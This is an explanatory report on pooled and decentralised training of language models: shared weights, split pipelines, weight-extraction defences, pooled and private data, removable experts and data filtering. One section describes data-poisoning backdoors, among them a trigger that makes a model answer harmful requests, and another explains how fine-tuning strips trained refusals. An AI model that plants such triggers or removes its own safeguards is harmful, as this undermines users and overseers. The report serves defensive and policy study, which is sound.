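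From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't reach the frontier this decade. The upper figure looks generous. Bitcoin miners get paid for answers that anyone can check instantly, whereas Gauntlet has to estimate each contribution's value from a few samples. Folding@home is the closer comparison, but much of its power came from home computers, which could not have joined Covenant-72B.

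Larger networks also waste more computation, because copies of the model that train separately drift apart. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight under DiLoCo has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a third, and that 10,000 copies might need six times as much compute as a cluster to get the same result. SparseLoCo reduces this waste but doesn't eliminate it. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests with an exchange every 50 steps, the best loss (lower is better) rose from 2.78 with eight peers to 2.88 with 32, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training.

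Later projects have had aims besides size. In July 2026, Pluralis Research reported an open run with 330 contributing machines, mostly consumer GPUs, which could take part because each held only part of the model. The resulting Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens, so it needed about 5 per cent of Covenant-72B's training compute. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run up to that point, but said it would now train several new models in parallel and concentrate on quality. It has since used Psyche for all the post-training of Hermes 4.3, which starts from an existing open-weight model with 36 billion parameters. Nous Research calls Hermes 4.3 its first production model made this way. Post-training takes less computation than pretraining, so it may suit a small network better.

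### Every peer keeps a copy

SparseLoCo gives every peer the complete, current weights at the end of each round. Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes at two bytes a weight, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. An observer could probably get a copy without training, because peers in Gauntlet post the keys to their storage on the blockchain. The observer would download a saved model and apply each round's messages to it.

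Suppose testers find on day 60 that the shared model can write working attacks on common software. The organisers can stop paying contributors and announce that there will be no further rounds. But up to 20 peers already have that day's weights, and they will learn from the announcement that the file is worth keeping. Any of them can publish it, sell it or go on training it, even though the testing took place before the official release. Training the model to refuse harmful requests would not help much either, because the peers' copies date from before post-training.

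Approving contributors in advance, as INTELLECT-1 did, lets organisers know who they are and hold them to a contract, but the contributors still have the model on their machines. Each new machine in that run downloaded the whole model from another, and the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model suggests that so many recipients will not keep a model confidential for long.

Covenant AI intended to publish its model anyway, and it released unfinished versions along with the final one. The model was weaker than others already available for download, so extra copies added little danger. The problem would become serious if a pooled run produced a model nearly as capable as the best ones, because it might be the first of its kind outside a company's servers. Epoch AI points out that such a run could also escape rules that governments enforce through large data centres.

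The organisers still control the training data. Covenant AI prepared the text and hosted it for the peers to download, and Gauntlet pays the peers for training on the text they receive. Covenant AI could have removed material on dangerous subjects before the first round. It could also have tested the model every few days and stopped training well before the model reached a limit, although it would have had to predict how much the next few days of training would add. A project that wants the option of withholding the finished model has to keep the complete weights from its own contributors, as Pluralis Research tried to do by splitting up the weights.

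## Training a model that no participant holds whole

A project can split a model among contributors instead of giving each one a full copy. A language model processes text through a series of layers, so one machine can hold the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Each block of consecutive layers is called a pipeline stage. A contributor who copies one stage cannot use it by itself to write text.

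Splitting the model also reduces the hardware each participant needs, because a machine needs memory only for its own stage. Each peer in the Covenant-72B run needed about eight data-centre GPUs, while Pluralis Research let participants help train Pluralis-8B with a single 24-gigabyte consumer GPU.

### How Agora trains a model in pieces

Agora, the company's training system, divided the 32 layers of Pluralis-8B into seven stages. The first held six layers and the table that turns tokens into numbers, the five middle stages held four layers each, and the last held six layers and the part that predicts the next token. Several machines held a copy of each stage, so training could continue when one dropped out.

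1. A coordinating program, which holds no weights, sends a passage of text to a machine in the first stage.
2. The machine runs its layers and returns the result. The program passes this on to a machine in the next stage, choosing faster machines more often.
3. The last stage compares its predictions with the real text and calculates the error.
4. The program sends corrections back through the same machines in reverse order, and each works out how its own weights should change.
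5. Once the machines in a stage have together processed 2,048 passages, each updates its weights.

Copies of the same stage drift apart because each learns from different passages. To limit this, they average 5 per cent of their weights every 20 steps, taking a different 5 per cent each time, so covering all the weights takes 400 steps. Training continues during the averaging.

Sending the signal between stages was a harder problem. For a passage of 4,096 tokens, each stage produces 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 megabits. A 200-megabit-per-second connection would need more than three seconds to send that, while a middle stage processes a passage in about 0.3 seconds. Pluralis designed the model so that all its layers write their results in a shared set of about 51 directions. A machine then sends about 51 numbers per token instead of 5,120, so sending the whole passage takes roughly 0.03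 seconds.

### What the run achieved

Training on the 500 billion tokens took 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The 330 contributor machines belonged to 176 operators. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Around step 40,000, many machines left at once and the model's loss rose briefly, but it recovered within a few thousand steps.

Agora processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could in theory perform, about 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional cluster of H100 GPUs training a model of similar size. GPU use varied widely between stages. In a stable period of the run, GPUs in the middle stages, where contributors took part, were busy 42 to 50 per cent of the time. Pluralis's own machines in the first and last stages were busy 87 and 81 per cent of the time. Pluralis had put more machines than necessary in the middle stages so that the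 run would not slow when contributors left.

To check the quality of the training, Pluralis trained the same design on an ordinary cluster for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The cluster model's loss was slightly lower. The small difference is good evidence that unreliable machines and slow connections did little damage, at least up to that point. But the cluster model had the same restriction on its layers, so the comparison does not show whether that restriction made the model worse.

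Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models would suit this method better. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the computing within them, so each machine spends a smaller share of its time waiting. Adding more stages cancels part of this gain, because every passage must then cross the internet more times.

Pluralis admitted about 60 contributor machines at a time. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, 404 of which never got a place. Pluralis could not admit everyone because, with more copies of a stage, the copies would have drifted further apart.

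### What Pluralis still ran

Anyone with suitable hardware could apply without personal approval, but Pluralis ran the service that admitted machines. The service checked each machine's memory, connection and software, and assigned it to a stage. It also issued short-lived credentials, so the company could shut a machine out by refusing to renew them, but this would not erase the stage the machine had already copied.

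Only the company ran the first and last stages. It also ran four machines in each middle stage, and only its machines averaged the weights. The first and last stages accounted for 30 per cent of the computing power in the stable period. If the company's other machines were equally fast, it supplied more than half of the total. A snapshot of Avraham and colleagues' public dashboard from early in the run showed the company's share at 92 per cent.

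Pluralis could have assembled the full model, because it had machines in every stage and saved copies of the weights every 500 steps, which newcomers used to catch up. The claim by Avraham and colleagues that no single party ever possesses the full weights was therefore true only of the contributors. The researchers acknowledge that the run depended on the company's machines, and they hope to remove the need for a central organiser later.

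For now, the company's role protects the model from everyone else. If the storage service gave each operator only its own stage, all 176 operators working together could have copied only 20 of the 32 layers and would have had to train replacements for the other 12. The run did not test how much that would cost, but it may be far less than training a whole model.

### How to make old copies useless

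A network without a central organiser would have to let strangers into every stage. Someone could then copy one stage, leave, and rejoin under a new name to copy another, until they had the whole model. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), also at Pluralis, propose defending against this by continually changing the weights so that stages copied at different times don't work together.

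The method uses matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix is invertible if another matrix, called its inverse, undoes its effect. At each change, one stage generates a random invertible matrix and multiplies its outgoing weights by it. The next stage multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse. The two multiplications cancel out, so the model's output stays the same. Both machines then delete the matrix.

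Suppose two stages each have a 2 × 2 weight matrix. The random matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn, and its inverse has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The input is (1, 1).

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| First stage's weights, by row | (1, 2) and (0, 1) | (−2, 1) and (−1, 0) |
| Signal sent to the second stage | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |
| Second stage's weights, by row | (2, 0) and (1, 1) | (−1, −1) and (2, 0) |
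| Output | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |

The second stage computes the output by multiplying each number in the signal by the matching row of its weights and adding the results. Before the change, this gives 1 × (2, 0) + 3 × (1, 1) = (5, 3). Afterwards, it gives −3 × (−1, −1) + 1 × (2, 0), which is also (5, 3). But an attacker who combines the new first stage with the old second stage gets −3 × (2, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (−5, 1), which is wrong.

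An attacker who was present for this change would know the matrix and could undo it, but could not undo a series of changes that included some they had missed. Newcomers therefore have to wait for two changes before they receive a stage, so that no one can leave one stage and enter another while the copies still match.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which part of the signal bypasses each layer. This bypass helps the defence because it ties a stage's weights to the changes at both of its ends. An attacker therefore needs all the stages from within three consecutive time steps, where each change starts a new step. They can't match the stages in pairs over several months and then join the pairs.

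### The chance of collecting every stage

Long and colleagues estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed. In their formulas, *p* is the attacker's share of all machines, *R* is the number of copies of each stage, *S* is the number of stages and *T* is the number of time steps.

**without the method: (pRT)^S**

**with the method: (T − 2)(3pR)^S**

An attacker's chance of getting a particular stage in one time step is roughly *pR*. Without the method, the attacker has all *T* steps to get each stage. With it, they must get every stage within three consecutive steps, and there are *T* − 2 such periods.

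Suppose 1,000 machines are available and an attacker controls ten of them, so *p* is 0.01. The model has eight stages with five copies of each, and the network goes through 10,000 time steps. Without the method, the formula reaches 1 after only 20 steps, since 0.01 × 5 × 20 = 1. It is a poor approximation by then. The exact version from which Long and colleagues derive it gives about 3 per cent after 20 steps, 95 per cent after 100 and near certainty well before 10,000. With the method, the chance is much smaller:

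**9,998 × (3 × 0.01 × 5)⁸ ≈ 0.0026, or 0.26 per cent**

The exact version gives 0.15 per cent. Both figures assume that the network assigns machines to stages at random in every step, that far more machines are available than it needs at once, and that most participants are honest. Long and colleagues suggest keeping each machine in the same stage, which should make an attack harder still. Even so, changing one of the numbers chosen for the exact version changes the result greatly.

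| Change to the example | Chance of collecting every stage |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| The attacker controls 2% of the machines, not 1% | 20% |
| Each stage has 16 copies, not 5 | 99% |
| The network runs for a year, with a change every 30 seconds | 14% |

Sixteen copies is realistic, because the middle stages of Pluralis-8B had about that many. Extra copies share the work and replace machines that leave, but they also give an attacker more places to get in. A network large enough to train a very big model would need to limit the number of copies or make sure nobody could secretly control even 1 per cent of its machines.

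The year of operation matters because a finished model stays valuable as long as people use it. During training, a stolen stage soon goes out of date, but after training, only the random matrices keep old copies from matching.

### What the tests found

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 changes to two models, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion). At 32-bit precision, the models predicted text as well as before. At the lower precisions that developers often use to save memory, rounding errors built up until the models were useless. Keeping a high-precision copy of the weights on disk and applying each change to that copy solved the problem.

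With a change every 30 seconds, running the Llama model took about 3 per cent longer and used 10 per cent more GPU memory and 0.1 per cent more bandwidth. In separate tests on three sizes of GPT-2, the method added 1.6 per cent to training time and barely affected the final loss. Overheads this small are unlikely to stop anyone from using the method.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who had collected every stage, but at different times. The assembled 1-billion-parameter model initially performed about as badly as one with random weights. Further training repaired it, but reaching a modest standard took at least 60 per cent of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch, and reaching a higher standard took about 80 per cent.

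The 60 per cent figure may be too optimistic for a real network. Long and colleagues treated every layer as a stage, so the stolen model had a mismatch after each layer. Pluralis-8B had only six boundaries between its stages, and a model with fewer mismatches may be easier to repair. Someone who wanted a single dangerous ability might also accept a model that was worse at everything else, and the tests did not measure how much training such a model would need.

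An attacker could also work out the missing matrices by comparing the signals between stages. If the same signal passed through a boundary at two different times, the attacker might be able to use ordinary algebra to calculate the combined effect of all the changes in between. The attacker could force this by sending false signals, so Long and colleagues recommend comparing each machine's output with that of other copies. They have not tested this defence against an attacker trying to avoid detection.

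All their experiments simulated the network on a single machine. They did not test attacks that exploit timing or other hardware traces. Nor has anyone shown that the method works together with the compression and occasional averaging that Agora needs. Pluralis-8B used AdamW, a common training algorithm. The method does not support AdamW because it cannot convert AdamW's records when the weights change. Long and colleagues used Muon instead. The largest public run on Agora and the best evidence that its weights can be kept secret therefore come from separate experiments.

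### Who can refuse access

Pluralis developed these methods so that contributors could earn money. Its *A Third Path* says that both a model's creators and those who help train it should be able to profit from it. If any contributor could take the weights, they could offer the model elsewhere and undercut the network that paid for it. Long and colleagues therefore aim to make copying too expensive to be worthwhile. They think an attack is probably out of reach if it costs more than a tenth as much as the original training.

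That may be enough to protect a business, but a government that wanted a model for cyberattacks might pay 60 per cent of the training cost. A customer could also distil the model from the network's answers, without collecting any weights.

If the weights do stay inside the network, the network can offer hosted access and charge for each request. It can also monitor requests and refuse them, which Covenant AI could not do with the copies on its peers' machines. But someone must have the authority to refuse, and splitting up the weights does not determine who has it.

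In Agora, Pluralis has that authority. If its testers found that an unfinished model could write working attacks on common software, the company could stop training by switching off the first and last stages. Contributors would keep the fragments they had copied, but none of them would have a working model. If the company later succeeds in removing the central organiser, stopping training after such a discovery will require agreement among strangers who earn money for as long as the network runs.

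Long and colleagues warn that their method could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown, because it prevents outsiders from inspecting the weights or disabling the model. They suggest that a varied group of participants should monitor the model and enforce rules on its use, but they do not say how that group would force the other machines to stop.

A project that wants to use this design for safety could give one stage to an organisation that earns nothing from the model, such as a university or public computing centre. The model could not run without that stage, so the organisation could shut down the model by turning off its own machines. The other participants would have to train a replacement stage to continue. The organisation would have to keep every copy of its stage private, and the project would have to agree in advance which test results required a shutdown.

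Testing would also need special arrangements. Testers can send questions through the network like any customer, but a worst-case fine-tuning test requires changing the weights. Either the participants holding each stage must all take part in that training, or someone trusted must assemble the complete model. If neither is possible, the network may be running a model whose dangers nobody has properly measured.

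## Pooling training data, including data its owners keep

Once partners have decided who holds the weights, they still have to decide what the model will learn from. They can pool text by publishing it, so that anyone can train on it and check it. But hospitals, publishers and companies own text that they can't or won't publish. Some might still let a model learn from it, as long as the text never left their computers.

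### From The Pile to Common Pile

On 31 December 2020, EleutherAI released The Pile, a free collection of 886 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code and film subtitles. It became one of the most widely used training sets. It also included Books3, a set of books copied from a piracy website. In July 2023, a Danish anti-piracy group forced Books3 offline with copyright notices, and The Pile later disappeared from its original site. Copies still circulate on file-sharing services, so published data is as hard to withdraw as published model weights.

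EleutherAI and more than a dozen partners then built a replacement from text that is out of copyright or that its owners let anyone use, change and share. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

Checking the licences was hard because people often repost work they do not own under a free licence, a problem known as licence laundering. Kandpal and colleagues rejected an existing set of YouTube transcripts for this reason and picked more than 2,000 channels by hand. For web pages, they used software to look for Creative Commons notices. Such a notice may cover only one photograph on the page, so team members checked the 1,000 sites with the most text and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They also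 note that the open licences on several large web collections cover the collection but not the documents in it. They expect that some licensing mistakes remain in their own collection.

A newcomer can now download the finished corpus, the code that produced it and a version ready for training. In that version, the team has already filtered out scanning errors, toxic text, email addresses and near-duplicates. The team used it to train Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives:

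**6 × 7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP**

At the speed of the larger Olmo 3 run, that would take about 31,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $61,000 at $2 an hour, which some university departments could afford. Comma beat older models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at code and weaker at everyday common sense. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 times as many tokens, did better than Comma on most tests.

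The supply of openly licensed text is also limited. To train a second version of Comma on 2 trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. A newcomer can build a respectable small model from text that anyone can inspect, but a frontier-scale model needs far more text, so its developers have to use web text without permission or persuade owners to contribute.

### How few documents can plant a hidden behaviour

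If many people can contribute to a corpus, an attacker may be among them. By adding poisoned documents, the attacker can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the phrase.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They work mainly at AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI and data science.

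The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other 36, all in the two smallest sizes, were trained on about 10 or 40. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. A poisoned document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

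With 250 documents, the attack worked at every size, while 100 were too few. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the share of the largest model's training text was tiny:

**250 × 1,680 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016 per cent**

The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not dilute the attack.

Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor more dangerous than one that produces gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse whenever the prompt contained the trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This matters to joint projects because developers often get fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could pose as one.

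The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished frontier model. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training. In another experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. Anthropic limits the main finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Planting a complicated behaviour, such as sabotage by an agent, may take more documents. Even so, a project should not rely on the size of its corpus for protection.

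### Checks a joint project can make

Reading a sample of the documents will not help much. Suppose a partner supplies 10 million documents and 250 of them are poisoned. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has only about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing even one. The project needs checks that cover the whole set:

- Record who supplied each document and store a digital fingerprint of it, so that nobody can alter it between the review and the training run.
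- Search for odd phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents. Testers can then train a small model on the data and try these phrases as possible triggers.
- Remove text that is statistically improbable. The filter that Kandpal and colleagues used for scanning errors would probably catch random tokens, but not a fluent answer to a harmful request.
- Keep the most trusted sources for the last phase of training, which may weaken a backdoor that the other checks missed.

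Fine-tuning examples deserve the closest review, because there are fewer of them and they directly shape how the model responds to requests. Review also lets a project look for dangerous subjects it wants to leave out. But reviewers must be able to read the data, and some owners will not allow that.

### Why federated learning is little used for language models

Federated learning is an established way to train on data that stays with its owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and regularly sends the resulting update to a central server (Zhang, Ding and Low, 2025, *PC-MoE*). The server combines the updates and returns an improved model to every owner. DiLoCo works similarly, but its sites usually train on similar shares of one corpus. A hospital and a newspaper have very different text, so their updates may change the model in conflicting ways.

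The updates can also reveal the data. An attacker who sees a complete gradient can search for text that would have produced it. Owners can add random noise to hide their text, but this makes the model worse. They also have to train at the same time and keep exchanging updates, which takes a lot of resources for a large model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives synchronisation overhead and the loss of performance as the reasons why few developers use federated learning for language models. It is also hard for an owner to withdraw later, because all the contributions have blended into the same weights.

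Zhang and colleagues propose giving each owner some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. The owners exchange the signals passing between experts but keep their text and most of their weights. In a fine-tuning test with eight participants, the average score was 40.3 per cent, compared with 38.6 when each trained alone and 40.9 when they pooled their data. Each participant needed about a third of the usual GPU memory. An attempt to reconstruct the text recovered a few single words but no pairs of words. However, the method assumes that all participants follow the training procedure, though it allows for some secretly comparing what they see. The finished model also needs the other owners' machines every time someone uses it.

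### How FlexOlmo joins separately trained experts

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, lets data owners train at different times without exchanging anything during training, and contribute model weights instead of text.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. FlexOlmo's experts are alternative versions of the feedforward parts.

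1. The organisers train an ordinary model on public text and give every owner a copy. Shi and colleagues' public model had 7 billion parameters and took three days to train on 512 GPUs.
2. Each owner duplicates the feedforward parts, which gives a model with two experts. One is the public expert, and the other will become the owner's.
3. The owner freezes the public expert and the attention parts, then trains its own expert on its own text. In the experiments, this took 50 billion tokens.
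4. The owner also trains a router row, a list of 4,096 numbers that describes the kind of text its expert suits. The row starts as an average of numerical summaries of 1,000 of the owner's documents.
5. The owner sends the expert and the row to the organisers, who stack all the rows to form a complete router. They do not need to train the combined model, although a short round of router training on public text improves it slightly.

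Every owner trains an expert to work with the same frozen public model, so the experts also work reasonably well with one another. In a smaller test with four experts, the average score was 46.7 with this method and 38.8 when the owners trained without the frozen model. The public model alone scored 36.9.

To choose experts for a token, the router multiplies the token's signal by each row, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score. But the owners trained their rows separately, so each row has only ever competed with the public one. A news expert may have learned to claim any text that looks slightly more like news than like the general web, including text that suits another expert better. FlexOlmo therefore gives each owner's expert a negative bias, which raises the score it needs:

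**choose the owner's expert if its score + its bias > the public expert's score**

Suppose a token gets these scores.

| Expert | Score | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.0 | none | 1.0 |
| News | 1.3 | −0.2 | 1.1 |
| Code | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |

If the model uses one expert per token, it chooses the news expert, whose total of 1.1 is higher than the public expert's 1.0. If the news expert's score were 1.1 instead of 1.3, the model would choose it without the bias, but the bias would lower its total to 0.9 and the model would choose the public expert. If the news publisher withdraws, the organisers delete its expert and its row. The public expert then has the highest total and processes the token. The other scores do not change, so nobody has to retrain anything.

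The full FlexOlmo model uses four of its eight experts for each token and mixes their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores. If one of the four is removed, the expert with the next-highest score replaces it.

### How well the combined model worked

The full model has 37 billion parameters, of which about 20 billion are active for each token. Besides the public expert, it has seven experts trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. These datasets stand in for closed data. Shi and colleagues had access to all of them, and some had once been freely available, so the experiment did not involve an organisation, such as a hospital or publisher, that was withholding its data.

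Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41 per cent over the public model on 31 tasks. That is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the average score rises from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of about 24 per cent. Much of the improvement came from subjects in which the public model was very weak. The mathematics score rose from 8.2 to 48.5 and the coding score from 1.1 to 17.2.

FlexOlmo also scored 10.1 per cent higher than the best earlier method of combining separately trained models, which averages their predictions. That method was better at code, though, and the mathematics expert alone was better at mathematics than the full FlexOlmo model. The comparison with single experts may be slightly unfair. *FlexMoRE* (2026) notes that Shi and colleagues tested each expert without the public model, although each was trained with that model and would be used with it.

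Keeping the data apart lowered performance most clearly in the test with four experts, where FlexOlmo averaged 47.8 and a conventional mixture-of-experts model trained on all the data together scored 51.5. However, the conventional model needed about twice as much computing, and it scored only 46.3 when given the same amount as FlexOlmo. An owner who refuses to share text therefore need not hold the project back much.

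In another test, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a stronger public model. The combined model scored 52.8, against 49.8 for an ordinary model with the same training budget, but needed 2.5 times as much computing to run. *FlexMoRE* tries to make the experts smaller by storing each one as a compact set of changes to the public expert.

### What removing an expert guarantees

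When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news but changed little on other tasks. No remaining part of the model had trained on the news set, so the removal was complete, which is very hard to achieve in an ordinary model.

But the guarantee covers only the dataset, not the knowledge in it. The public model may have been trained on a blog that quotes the publisher's articles, and another owner may hold copies of them. If a laboratory withdraws its papers on a virus, the model may still have learned much of their content from textbooks and reviews.

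An owner also cannot withdraw its expert from copies that the organisers don't control. The Allen Institute published FlexOlmo's weights, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep using every expert. An owner who wants a lasting right to withdraw should insist on a contract that requires hosted access.

The partners also can't inspect one another's text for poisoned documents. They can test a new expert before accepting it and remove it if they later find a backdoor, which is easier than repairing a single model trained on everyone's text. But testing takes more work when experts can be added or removed. Seven removable experts allow 2⁷ = 128 versions of the model, and a safe result for one version does not prove that another is safe.

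### Whether private text leaks

An expert's weights may contain some of its owner's text word for word. To measure this, Shi and colleagues prompted the model ten times with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set, generating 256 more tokens each time. They counted a document as leaked if any of the ten outputs was at least 90 per cent similar to the original.

| Model | Documents leaked |
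|---|---|
| Public model, which had not seen the mathematics set | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Ordinary model trained on the mathematics set | 1.6% |

To check that their attack worked, the researchers also tried it on a model trained for 100 passes over a small dataset, and recovered 60 per cent of the documents. They think the mathematics results are probably close to the worst case for FlexOlmo, because the mathematics dataset was small and the expert was trained on it for three passes.

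The risk is low for a textbook publisher, but 0.7 per cent is 70 documents in 10,000. A hospital could not accept that for patient records, even though an attacker would need to know how a record begins. People who hold the weights can also try other attacks. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend that owners of sensitive text use differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the trained model:

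**chance of a result with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ**

The "result" can be any outcome of training, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. With ε = 1, including the record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. With ε = 8, that limit rises to almost 3,000 times. To stay within such a limit, the owner caps each record's influence on every update and adds random noise.

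This is difficult in a mixture-of-experts model. The shared parts learn from every record, but each expert learns only from the few that reach it, so the same amount of noise can drown out what it learns. *RAPTOR* (Dm, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2026) trains the shared parts and the experts in turn, with separate caps and noise. It assigns each record to one expert, called the record's "owner", a term unrelated to who owns the data. Because a record can then change only one expert, updating all the experts in a layer uses no more of the privacy allowance than updating one.

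RAPTOR scored up to 3.24 percentage points higher than other private training methods on language tasks, and its gains were usually largest where the privacy limit was strictest. Dm and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning existing models and protected the experts in only one layer. They did not try it on experts that separate owners had trained, as in FlexOlmo. The privacy guarantee applies to single records, so a patient with fifty records in the set has weaker protection than a patient with one.

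### Could a removable expert hold dangerous knowledge?

A project that can remove a publisher's articles might also be able to put dangerous knowledge in an expert that only approved users receive. A vaccine laboratory could train an expert on its restricted virus data and offer it to vetted researchers, while everyone else would get the model without it. FlexOlmo already allows this for data that nobody else has. It is harder to restrict dangerous knowledge that the public model has already learned from the open web.

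In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move hazardous knowledge out of an already trained mixture-of-experts model. Their method, REX, copies the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. They then train the copies only on hazardous text and the original experts only on ordinary text, so the originals gradually lose much of what they knew about the dangerous subject. They delete the copies to make the public version. Some hazardous knowledge remains, so they finish with a light round of unlearning, which is training that suppresses particular knowledge.

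They applied REX to a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and measured the results with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. The original model answered 83.2 per cent correctly and the public version 32.4 per cent, while general knowledge scores fell by less than three points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised the public version's score to 42.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 44.1 to 78.3 per cent for a model treated with the best of nine unlearning methods.

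These results are promising, but they do not show that the public version would withstand an attacker. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer fine-tunes the full model and then removes the extra experts. During fine-tuning, these experts can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model. Someone who downloads the public version gets a model without these experts and may deliberately fine-tune it on hazardous text.

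A developer can also separate the knowledge from the start. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model before pretraining and used each mainly for one subject. They trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Switching off a module worked about as well as training a separate model without that subject's data, and one training run replaced five. The separation held in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Restoring a missing subject with about half a million tokens of fine-tuning was about as hard as teaching it to a model never trained on that data. The researchers expect a more determined attacker to partly succeed against either model.

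An earlier test with children's stories shows why removal can't be complete. When Roland and colleagues switched off the module for stories about deadlines, the model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 61 per cent of its training. A model that had never seen those stories matched the ordinary model after 65 per cent. Both had learned a good deal from the other stories. Virology also overlaps with the rest of biology, though probably less than the deadline stories overlap with the others.

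A removable expert is also easy to steal. Each of FlexOlmo's seven added experts has roughly 4 billion parameters and takes up less than 10 gigabytes. If the public version is downloadable and one approved user leaks the missing expert, anyone can combine the two to recover the full model. The developer should therefore give approved users only hosted access to the dangerous expert, even if it publishes everything else.

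## Limiting dangerous capabilities before release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can rely only on limits built into the weights. Developers usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, but this limit is among the easiest to remove.

### Why trained refusal does not protect published weights

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests during post-training, by showing it examples of such requests paired with refusals or by rewarding it for declining. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining in place, so a model that declines a question about a pathogen usually still contains the answer.

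*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of such late training as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Anyone with the weights can get past the wrapper with a little more training. In the studies the paper reviews, even safeguards designed to withstand this failed within several hundred steps (updates of the weights), compared with the 60,000 steps it took to pretrain Pluralis-8B.

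Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the person doing it intends no harm, because training on harmless text also has this effect. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its contracts, for example, can weaken the refusals without noticing.

Refusals stop people who lack the skill or patience to alter a model, and they work better on a hosted model, whose weights customers can't reach. But a developer about to release a model's weights should assess the model as if its refusals were already gone. Some open models have few refusals to remove, as AISI and CAISI found when they tested Kimi K3. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reports in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

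### Filtering the pretraining data

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so a developer can remove hazardous text before pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at EleutherAI and AISI, tested whether this gives a model more tamper resistance, meaning that it withstands more further training before the missing capability returns. They designed a filter for hazardous biology with two stages:

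1. A program searches every document for terms that a language model has extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90 per cent of the total, go straight into the training set.
2. A small classifier, which the team trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, examines the rest and removes those it judges hazardous.

Running the filter took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, which costs roughly $6,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The classifier required less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train a model.

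The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training set.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the results with WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that Jin and colleagues also used for REX. A model can score 46 per cent on this test just by always picking the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss of general ability.

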